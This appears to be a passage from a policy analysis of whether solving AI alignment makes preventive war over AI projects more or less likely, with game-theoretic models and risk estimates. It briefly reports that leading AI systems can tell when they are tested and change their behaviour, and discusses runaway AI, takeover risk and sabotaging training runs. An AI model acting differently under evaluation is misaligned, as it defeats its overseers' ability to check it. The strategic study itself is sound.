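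The Iranian strikes on three Amazon data centres in March 2026 are the only direct evidence about physical attacks on such sites. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon groups its data centres so that customers can carry on if one site fails, but this was not enough in the United Arab Emirates, where it lost two of three sites. Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

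That advice supports the view that AI is hard to destroy. A few inexpensive drones caused major disruption, but much of the work could move to other countries. The strikes did little to the leading American laboratories, which do most of their training in the United States. We also can't learn much about escalation from the strikes, because nobody could separate the American reaction to them from the American reaction to the rest of the war.

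### The false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident that spring involved the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN report, revealed that the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an Intercept article based on CNN's report, describes the incident as a case in which AI could have led to human extinction.

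An analyst in US special operations had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write the report, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

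The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but China has put up with something similar. In 1993 the United States said a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious and demanded an apology. It didn't get one, but it took no military action. China is far stronger in 2026 and might have reacted differently, particularly if somebody had died.

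This incident is relevant to the risk of acting on bad intelligence, but it did not involve an AI project and so is not evidence that states would attack one. An inspector could have settled the claim about the ship by opening a container, yet forces were on their way before anyone checked. A report that a rival was weeks from a decisive AI system would be much harder to check, and analysts would probably use AI to write it. Officials had to slow the operation down to catch the mistake, and a government that thought it was running out of time would be less willing to do that.

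The Chinese response was mild, at least in public. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. It appeared four days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, when Beijing had good reason to be polite, and the news came months after the danger had passed. Chinese officials watching American troops climb aboard in the spring would not have known that a chatbot was the cause.

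### Taiwan as a route to war

Taiwan's advanced chip factories resemble a nuclear plant more than any data centre does. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including most of the chips that train American AI, in a handful of factories. These take years and many billions of dollars to build, and depend on engineers and suppliers that no other country could quickly replace.

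China would also suffer if these factories stopped, because it trades heavily with Taiwan and still buys some chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. But American export controls have already forced Chinese AI companies to rely more on chips made at home, so they would lose less than American companies would. The controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, but the tighter they become, the less China would lose from a shutdown, which weakens one of its reasons to leave Taiwan alone.

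A blockade would be enough, because Taiwan imports almost all of its energy. Beijing could present it as a dispute over sovereignty and never mention AI. China's leaders might find this more attractive than bombing data centres in Virginia or Texas, because a blockade would not begin with an attack on American soil and they consider Taiwan part of China.

An attack on Taiwan would hold back American AI slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the stock of chips had been doubling every year and new supplies stopped almost completely, the United States would have half as much computing power after one year as it would otherwise have had, and a quarter after two. That could change the outcome of a long race, so a government that expected to fall further behind every year might gain a lot from attacking. A government that feared an imminent breakthrough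 would gain little, because the loss of new chips would hardly affect a project three months from success, especially if the project could do its training runs with chips it already had.

The factories could also raise the stakes in a war that began for other reasons. American leaders who thought AI would decide the future balance of power would be less willing to let China capture TSMC, and might prefer to see the factories destroyed. In *Broken Nest* (2021), the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded, to make the island less attractive to conquer. The threat might deter China if it wanted the chips, but would not if its main aim was to keep them from the United States.

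TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce American dependence on Taiwan. That would make a blockade less damaging, but it also means China's leverage is greatest now. Some people in Taiwan worry that the United States will be less committed to defending them once it can make the chips at home. Until then, American commanders who saw Chinese ships surrounding the island would have to decide whether China was targeting the chip supply or preparing to invade, though the first days of either would look much the same.

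## Does solving alignment make an attack more or less likely?

Suppose state A's researchers solve alignment while state B's leaders are deciding whether to attack A's AI project. B might decide against attacking because A's system is no longer likely to escape, or it might attack because A's leaders can now rely on the system.

### Why it could make an attack more likely

Few generals would let an AI system that might ignore its orders run their air defences. While control is in doubt, B can therefore hope that A will leave its AI in the laboratory, or that A will use it and suffer the consequences. Solving alignment weakens both hopes because it makes the AI usable as a weapon. Rendall and colleagues expect the most powerful AI systems to come from states that want more international influence, and they think this could create a risk of catastrophe even if the systems are aligned.

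A also loses a reason to wait. Amodei and others want to slow down mainly to get more time for alignment research, and that reason is much weaker once the research has succeeded. If A speeds up, B has less time when an attack could still make a difference.

Fear of losing control of AI also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. In RAND's exercises, the participants who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low if countries jointly halt frontier AI development and high if the United States races ahead with a national project. But they favour a halt mainly because they think it is the best way to avoid losing control. If alignment were solved, governments would have less reason to agree to a halt, the policy that Barnett and Scher consider least likely to lead to war.

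Katzke and Futerman describe war and loss of control as successive barriers a state has to get past to win a race. War comes first, because B has to attack before A's system is finished. Solving alignment removes the second barrier, loss of control, but this is of little use to A if B has already bombed A's data centres.

### Why it could make an attack less likely

Solving alignment removes the fear of a runaway system, which Mazarr names in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as one possible cause of a preventive war. It also makes an attack harder to justify to other countries. A runaway system would threaten A's own allies, so some of them might quietly welcome an attack that stopped it. But if B attacks when everyone knows that A can control its AI, B will look like it started a war to protect its own position.

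A trusted system could also help the two sides make a deal. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow states to make binding commitments. For example, an AI inspector could read every record in A's data centres and report to B only whether A had complied. Unlike a human inspector, it could then erase its memory of what it had read.

This would require more than aligning an AI with its owner, because B has no reason to trust an inspector that A built and controls. The two states would have to build the inspector together, or each would need a way to check that it wasn't secretly working for the other. Binding commitments can also make a crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues expect them to create new opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation, since a state could also bind itself to carry out a threat.

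Finally, solving alignment makes it easier for A to slow down. If A has a nine-month lead and no longer needs that time for alignment research, it can use it for talks with B. It could also use the time to get further ahead, and B would have to guess which A would do.

### How the answer depends on what B believes

A simple inequality shows when each set of arguments wins. Let s be the chance that A keeps control of its system. D is B's loss if A does keep control, M is B's loss if control fails, and C is what an attack would cost B. Assume for now that an attack would certainly succeed. B attacks if

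s × D + (1 − s) × M > C

The left side is the loss B expects if it does nothing. Solving alignment raises s to 1, or close to it. B's expected loss then falls if B fears a runaway system more than it fears A, and rises if B fears A more. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and C is 60 throughout.

| What B believes | D | M | Expected loss when s is 0.5 | Expected loss when s is 1 | Effect of solving alignment |
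|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway system is the greater danger | 40 | 100 | 70 | 40 | Stops an attack |
| Only a system that A controls is dangerous | 70 | 0 | 35 | 70 | Causes an attack |
| Both would be ruinous | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | None: B attacks either way |
| Neither is worth a war | 20 | 50 | 35 | 20 | None: B never attacks |

If B mainly fears a runaway system, it stops wanting to attack once it thinks A has more than a two in three chance of keeping control. If B fears only A, it starts wanting to attack once it thinks that chance is above about 86 per cent. A government might not fear a loss of control if it thought an uncontrolled AI would not work, or would harm only the country that built it.

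*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases MAIM on the belief that a rival's superintelligence would be ruinous for a state whether or not the rival could control it. Delaney likewise writes that a misaligned American superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance, because it could disempower both countries. Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might rate the two equally. For a state that cares above all about its own survival, human extinction would be no worse than being at a rival's mercy.

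Individuals may see a large difference. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A leader who shared that view would be greatly relieved to learn that A had solved alignment, even if A was an enemy.

Chinese leaders have warned about the risks of AI, but there is little sign that they expect an American AGI to be decisive. They are therefore closest to believing that neither outcome is worth a war, in which case solving alignment would change nothing. But a convincing demonstration that A could control its AI would probably also show how powerful the AI was. B might then revise its estimates of both D and s, and become more frightened even if it had previously worried mainly about a runaway system.

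B's decision also depends on the cost of the attack. If B can corrupt a training run at a cost of 5, it will do so in all four cases, whether or not A has solved alignment. If the only way to stop A is a nuclear war that would cost B 200, B won't attack in any of them. Solving alignment therefore most affects whether B takes actions between these extremes, such as an open strike that it hopes will stay limited.

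A real attack might fail. If it had a 50% chance of success, B would compare what it would lose by attacking with half of the expected loss, and with the figures in the table, it would never attack. Solving alignment could make failure more likely, because A could trust its AI to help defend its data centres and plan a response.

The inequality also assumes that A will launch whatever the odds. Suppose that B mainly fears a runaway system, and that A is only 50 per cent likely to launch if its chance of controlling the system is 50 per cent. B's expected loss is then 35 instead of 70, so B does not attack. Now suppose that better methods raise A's chance of control to 60 per cent, which convinces A to launch. B's expected loss rises to 64, and B attacks. If A had solved the problem completely, B's expected loss would have been 40. A partial solution can therefore be more dangerous than either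 a complete solution or none.

### What models of AI races assume about safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that taking safety precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

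If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest safety level it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the maximum in the model, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent.

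The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams with maximum enmity have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities, because teams that find themselves close together take greater risks. This is an argument against openness between rivals, but it applies only while being safe slows a team down. Once teams can be perfectly safe without slowing down, none of them gains by neglecting safety.

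The loser still loses e, however. The model can't show how the loser would react, because teams in it choose only how careful to be and cannot attack each other.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states move over time through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. A state at the highest level can no longer cause a disaster, so this level is close to solved alignment. A state that reaches it deploys immediately and wins.

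Before that point, making the technology safer can backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both hold off if deploying their best version carries a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If they draw level, they deploy a weaker version. When safety research reduces the risk from 25 to 15 per cent, both states deploy their best version at once. With the model's settings, the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 16 per cent. Further progress reduces the danger, because both states are already deploying their best version and can't become less cautious. When enmity is high, states are more likely to take the risk anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

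This supports the idea that B could have the most to fear when A has only partly solved alignment. But the states in this model can't attack each other either. Stafford and colleagues only note a parallel with preventive attack, because a state may deploy early to stop a desperate rival from causing a disaster.

Both models also assume that losing to a rival is never worse than a disaster. In the terms used above, D cannot be larger than M, so they exclude cases where B fears A more than a runaway system. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to losing, but leave such cases out.

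*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows for attacks. In the simplest version, the United States and China each decide once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds of play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate.

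The outlook improves only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI. These could make it possible for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. The simpler versions of Root's model, which have no shared catastrophe, therefore resemble a world where governments have stopped worrying about control. They are the clearest formal support for the view that solving alignment could make an attack more likely. But solving alignment would remove only one of Root's three examples of shared danger, and the other two might be enough for the rivals to keep cooperating. The prediction of sabotage also depends on sabotage being worthwhile, which critics of MAIM dispute.

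### When only one side has the solution

If A solves alignment and B does not, they may disagree about how dangerous it is to race. The model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that both countries see the same risks, but it can be adapted. In the earlier example, careful development by both countries was worth 60 to each. Suppose A puts the shared harm from acceleration at 10, while B, which has no solution and doesn't trust A's, puts it at 40. A will accelerate whatever B does. B would have preferred to be careful, but if A accelerates, B expects 20 from accelerating too and −4 from staying careful. A's confidence alone is therefore enough to start a race that B joins despite considering it very dangerous.

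B may also decide to gamble on its own AI instead of attacking A's. Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind will deploy a risky system if it greatly fears losing and the system has a decent chance of winning. The danger arises when B is close enough to have that chance, but only with a risky system. B might give up if it fell further behind, and it could get the same performance more safely if it caught up.

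A would have a reason to attack B if it doubted that B could control its system. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B can. Because A is ahead, it would lose only 10 if B succeeded, but it would lose 100 if B lost control. A's expected loss from not attacking is therefore 73, which is more than the 60 it would lose by attacking. A would be attacking to protect itself from B's lack of control, but B would probably see the attack as an attempt to preserve A's monopoly, and both explanations could be true.

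Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A could therefore solve alignment, become confident in its AI, and then face misalignment again in the middle of a confrontation.

If B solves alignment while A remains ahead, B still has to fear that A's system will escape. But B can give A the solution instead of attacking.

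### When outsiders can't check the solution

B acts on its own estimate of s, so solving alignment doesn't change B's decision unless B believes the solution works. If A has solved alignment but B still thinks A has only an even chance of keeping control, B attacks a safe project when its main fear is a runaway system. The same doubt keeps B from attacking if it fears only what A can do with a controlled system.

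A can't remove B's doubt just by announcing that it has solved alignment. A has a reason to claim this falsely if it thinks B fears a runaway system, and a reason to hide a real solution if it thinks B fears American or Chinese dominance. B knows this, so it can't learn much from either an announcement or silence. A solution that B can't check would add to the ambiguity that Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) sees as a cause of miscalculation.

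Even direct access to A's model might not convince B that A has solved alignment. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. B would need to understand how A's method works, or have a test that the system couldn't recognise. If A gave B a copy of the model to test, it would also give away much of its lead.

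A may be mistaken too. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success with alignment could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have made people act as if deterrence will never fail. B's doubts would then be justified, but A might dismiss them as propaganda meant to slow it down.

B could exploit A's uncertainty. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim that it had, so that the United States could no longer trust its own models for military work. This would be much less risky than bombing a data centre. However, it makes sense only if B fears an AI that A controls more than one that A fails to control, because the tactic would make a runaway system more likely.

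### Whether sharing the solution would help

A could address some of these problems by sharing the solution with B. In the example where A expected to lose 73 from B's project, a method that gave B full control would reduce A's expected loss to 10, and A would no longer want to attack. B would also understand the method well enough to judge whether A's system was safe. If B mainly feared a runaway system, that could be enough to keep B from attacking.

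Sharing the method would help B less if B fears A itself. It would confirm that A can use its system as it likes, but would not limit what A does with it. B would become safer only if the method helped it develop a usable system of its own before A's lead became decisive. But then A would have to worry about a stronger B. In this example, the United States would again have a reason to attack if a controlled Chinese system caused it a loss of 65 instead of 10.

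In the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the coded locks on their nuclear warheads, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. The locks made unauthorised use less likely without making a warhead more destructive. Alignment methods are harder to separate from capability, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

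The effect also depends on how complete the solution is. Stafford and colleagues warn that sharing small safety improvements could encourage states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. They suggest that it would sometimes be better to wait until the research can make powerful systems much safer. Researchers could also focus on making weaker systems safe, so that states have an acceptable alternative to the most dangerous ones.

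A might get more from sharing if it asked for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

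An alignment method would be awkward to trade under such a pact, because once B has learned it, A can't take it back if B breaks the agreement. A could keep some leverage by promising further help, such as new tests and corrections as both countries' systems improve, and withdrawing it if B cheats. But B would then depend on A to keep B's AI safe, and it might not accept relying on a country it had recently thought of attacking.

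## How large is the remaining risk of war?

Burdette and Demelash call the probability of preventive war over AGI low but give no number. Other researchers have published probability estimates for related dangers, such as a nuclear war from any cause, or a disaster of any kind around the time powerful AI arrives. Almost none of these estimates are conditional on people being able to control the AI, so they need some adjustment before they can be applied to states A and B.

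The estimates also cover disasters of very different sizes. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Forecasters often define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people. A great-power war could be much smaller than either. The Second World War killed perhaps 75 million people, or around 3 per cent of the world's population at the time.

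### What researchers have guessed

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from all causes over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that about a tenth of that risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another in that time. That is about 1.7 percentage points, which 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports as more than a percentage point.

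Ord treated great-power war as a risk factor, something that makes other dangers worse as well as being dangerous in itself. The 1.7 per cent therefore includes cases in which a frightened government rushes out an AI that it can't control. Ord attributed about 60 per cent of the total risk to AI that doesn't share human goals. If war increases every danger by the same proportion, removing the share from such AI leaves about 0.7 per cent. That figure still covers all great-power wars over a century, many of which would have nothing to do with AI.

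Ord also wrote in the book that a war between great powers in the 2020s seemed almost unthinkable. Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk of nuclear war had since increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates the risk that war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 0.05 to 2 per cent, a 40-fold range. This estimate is narrower in scope than Ord's, since it excludes much of what he counted, such as the risk from a war that wrecks cooperation on AI safety.

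In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published guesses that separate AI takeover from other disasters. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of this. The other 9 covered all other causes, such as more destructive war and terrorism, whether AI caused the deaths directly or they happened in the rapid changes that followed.

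The 9 per cent is the closest of these guesses to the danger that remains once AI is controllable. It refers to the death of more than half of humanity, which is far worse than the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. It is not an estimate of the chance of war, let alone of a war started to stop an AI project. Christiano said the numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and could change from one day to the next, and that only one of them, a 15 per cent chance that AI built by humans takes over, had much to do with Christiano's own work.

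Christiano gave AI takeover a 22 per cent chance in total, including takeovers that most people survive. If we exclude all takeovers and keep everything else in proportion, the 9 per cent becomes 9 divided by 78, or about 12 per cent. This adjustment assumes that a world with controllable AI is just like a world in which AI happened not to take over. But in some worlds without a takeover, governments slowed AI down because they were afraid of it, and they might not do that once they could control it.

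Another researcher replied to Christiano with similar estimates, including a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse, but was more sceptical of disasters other than takeover. The researcher also gave a one in three chance that events would fit none of the categories, and suspected that the two sets of estimates were similar mainly because such numbers contain so little information.

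### The 2020 survey of AI researchers

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. They published the results in 2021. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. One scenario was a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI. The median estimate for war, as for each of the other four named scenarios, was between 10 and 12.5 per cent.

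The researchers' answers are shares of a total risk from AI that the survey didn't ask about, so they don't mean that the researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of war. If someone thinks the total risk is 10 per cent, a share of 12 per cent makes the risk from war 1.2 per cent, or 0.12 per cent if they think the total is 1 per cent.

Solving alignment can raise war's share of the total risk without making war more likely. In the survey, the median respondent gave half of the total risk to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Suppose the total is 10 per cent and solving alignment removes exactly that half. The total would fall to 5 per cent while the risk from war stayed at 1.2 per cent, so war's share would double from 12 to 24 per cent.

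The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random. Many also thought the most likely explanation was one the survey hadn't named, since "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent.

A later overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk describes versions of every scenario in the survey. In one that fits controllable AI, people use aligned AI to fight a war destructive enough to cause extinction. In the survey's war scenario, the AI could be aligned or not.

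### Forecasts of nuclear war and world war

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large forecasting exercises that cover nuclear war. Both compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked a different group about the next decade.

| Exercise | Participants | Event | Answers |
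|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters 4%, nuclear experts 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute nuclear survey, published 2024 | 41 superforecasters, 110 experts | A nuclear event kills more than 10 million people by 2045 | Superforecasters 1%, experts 4.5% |
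| Atlantic Council survey, late 2024 | 357 strategists and forecasters | A world war by 2035 | About 40% of respondents expected one |

The first two exercises report the median participant's probability. The Atlantic Council reports the proportion of people who said yes, which was 40 per cent. If everyone who said yes put the chance at 55 per cent and everyone else put it at 5 per cent, the average probability would be 25 per cent. The 40 per cent is good evidence that many strategists are worried, but it can't be used in a calculation as the probability of war.

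Spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' answers imply an annual risk of about 0.05 per cent in both exercises. That is odd, because the threshold was 800 million deaths in the first exercise and 10 million in the second, and a war that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one. The second event should therefore be more likely. The two groups answered at different times, and the superforecasters in 2022 may have expected the danger to grow later in the century. Still, the result suggests that forecasters have only a rough sense of how likely these events are.

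Small differences in annual risk matter greatly over time. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of failure passes 50 per cent after 69 years, but at 0.05 per cent a year that takes almost 1,400 years. A dangerous period of AI development might last only five or ten years.

None of the three exercises asked people to assume that alignment had been solved. Removing the cases in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe makes little difference to the 2022 tournament's estimates. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 per cent, so their nuclear figure would rise only from 4 to about 4.1 per cent. The experts put that chance at 12 per cent, so their nuclear figure would rise from 8 to about 9 per cent. This calculation leaves out how governments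 would behave differently if they trusted their AI. That effect could be much larger, and it might raise or lower the risk, depending on whether rivals fear a runaway system more than they fear each other.

These forecasts also predate the rapid AI progress of 2026. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2060 would have had little reason to account for a possible war over AGI in a forecast for 2045.

### How often great powers have fought

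The historical rate of great-power war is another starting point. Between 1815 and 1953 great powers fought one another at least seven times, or about once every 20 years. These wars were the Crimean War, the European wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the two world wars, and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought. There have been none since the Korean armistice in 1953.

Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace", but disagree about whether it shows a real decline in war. If great-power wars still came at random every 20 years on average, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of a gap as long as the one since the Korean War, so something seems to have changed. But only two of the seven wars were world wars. That is an average of one every 65 years over the 130 years to 1945, and at that rate there would be a 29 per cent chance of none since. The record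 is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary great-power wars have become rarer, but poor evidence about whether world wars, which would do the most harm, have too.

Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argued that the decline in war is real and attributed it partly to trade, democracy and changing attitudes to conquest. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the long peace could easily be a quiet stretch in a random process. It would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically clear change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones. But in 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård applied different statistical methods to the same kind of data and found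 a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in the mid-1960s.

Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* cites an estimate by Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, of a one in three risk of a war between great powers, in support of the view that the long peace may well end this century. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a figure for any period. If a war has not happened in n years, and we know nothing else, the chance of one in the next m years is

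m / (n + m + 1)

After 73 years without a great-power war, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/84 chance, or about 12 per cent, of one in the next ten years. This estimate does not account for Taiwan, AI or nuclear weapons. It also treats 1962 like any other peaceful year, although President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

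How far the record applies to controllable AI depends on why the peace has lasted. If trade and changed attitudes explain it, they could restrain B's leaders much as they have restrained others. If nuclear deterrence explains it, the record is reassuring only as long as nobody thinks AI can defeat a nuclear arsenal. If the peace has been mostly luck, the record gave little reassurance even before AI.

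### Multiplying five chances

Since none of these figures describes the danger directly, another approach is to break it into steps and multiply. For B's fear of A's controllable AI to end in a global catastrophe, five things have to happen:

- B expects A's AI to give A a decisive advantage.
- B detects the danger while it can still do something about it.
- B openly attacks A's project.
- The attack grows into a great-power war.
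- The war becomes a global catastrophe.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened and that people can control their AI. Together they cover the whole period in which one country might pull decisively ahead, not a single year. The numbers below are only meant to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Low case | High case | Low result so far | High result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
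| Expects a decisive advantage | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% |
| Detects it in time | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9% | 49% |
| Attacks | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45% | 19.6% |
| Great-power war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14% | 9.8% |
| Global catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 4.9% |

The high result is about 120 times the low one, although no single number in the high case is extreme. Reasonable-looking inputs could therefore lead one person to call war over AI unlikely and another to call it one of the gravest dangers of the century.

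The estimate depends most on the chance that B attacks. Raising only that chance from 0.05 to 0.4 increases the low estimate from 0.04 to 0.3 per cent, whereas raising any other single number to its high value leaves the estimate below 0.1 per cent. Lowering only the chance of attack from 0.4 to 0.05 cuts the high estimate from 4.9 to 0.6 per cent, and no other single change takes it below 2 per cent.

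This is partly because the range for that step is the widest. History supports a low number, since no state has ever carried out a preventive attack on the homeland of a well-armed nuclear power. But history might not be a good guide to what a state would do if it believed a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, because no state has ever believed that.

The range for the last step may be too narrow. A conventional war between the United States and China could kill millions of people and still be far from a global catastrophe, since even a repeat of the Second World War would not kill a tenth of humanity. A large nuclear war probably could kill that many, mostly through famine. A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that smoke from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people, though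 researchers at Los Alamos have found in other simulations that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. China also has far fewer warheads than Russia. If leaders were very likely to stop before a large nuclear exchange, the number for the last step might be 0.05, and the high result would fall from 4.9 to about 0.5 per cent.

### Why the steps can't be judged separately

The calculation goes wrong if the definition of a step changes partway through. If "attack" includes covert sabotage, the chance that B attacks might be 0.9, but a corrupted training run is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. With a 0.9 chance of an attack, a 0.02 chance that it grows into a war, and the other numbers from the high case, the result is about 0.4 per cent.

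Delaney's estimates are the closest published parallel to this product, and the error is easy to make with them. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power and a 60 per cent chance that its attacks delay American AI. The 60 per cent covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and Delaney expects the milder measures to be much more likely. Multiplying the two estimates by 0.5 for war and 0.5 for catastrophe would ignore this and give 10.5 per cent, more than twice the high result. Delaney's headline figure of about 25 per cent is the chance of a slowdown in which the United States backs down, which is closer to the opposite of a war.

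Delaney's estimates aren't conditional on solving alignment either. One reason Delaney gives for the 70 per cent is that a misaligned American superintelligence might take over and disempower China as well. Without that reason the figure might be lower, unless China became more afraid of American power as American control of AI improved.

The steps also affect one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard security formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three at once. Similarly, a sudden and obvious leap by A could make B more certain of its fears, more willing to attack, and quicker to escalate.

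Suppose the low and high cases are equally likely, and all five numbers rise or fall together. The average of the two results is then 2.5 per cent. Multiplying the midpoints of the five ranges instead gives 0.9 per cent, which underestimates the risk because it ignores the possibility that all five numbers are high for the same reason.

However, a change that makes one step more likely can make another less likely. Delaney argues that if AI progress is too fast, China may not notice the danger in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, B has a 0.9 chance of expecting its rival to gain a decisive advantage, but only a 0.2 chance of detecting this in time. With slow progress, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9. The overall chance that B gets past both steps is then 13.5 per cent, whereas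 multiplying the average chances for each step would give 27.5 per cent, about twice as much. The danger is greatest at a moderate speed, which Delaney thinks would mean months to years.

### Wars that the product leaves out

The five steps describe one route to war, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader's AI project. The leader could also attack the other state to preserve its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. An unintended war could start if automated weapons escalated a minor clash, or if an AI race made a crisis over Taiwan harder to settle. Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps also gives the risk for only a single episode. If three countries in turn came close to a decisive lead, and the high case applied to each, the total risk would be about 14 per cent.

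AI could also change the risk of war even if no one attacks an AI project. Laplace's rule gives about a 12 per cent chance of a great-power war in the next decade. If distrust over AI raised that chance to 15 per cent, the increase of 3 percentage points would be more than 20 times the 0.14 per cent chance of war from a preventive attack in the low case. If better intelligence and AI-assisted inspections lowered it to 9 per cent, controllable AI would make war less likely overall in the low case. In the high case, the 9.8 per cent chance of war from a preventive attack would be larger than either change.
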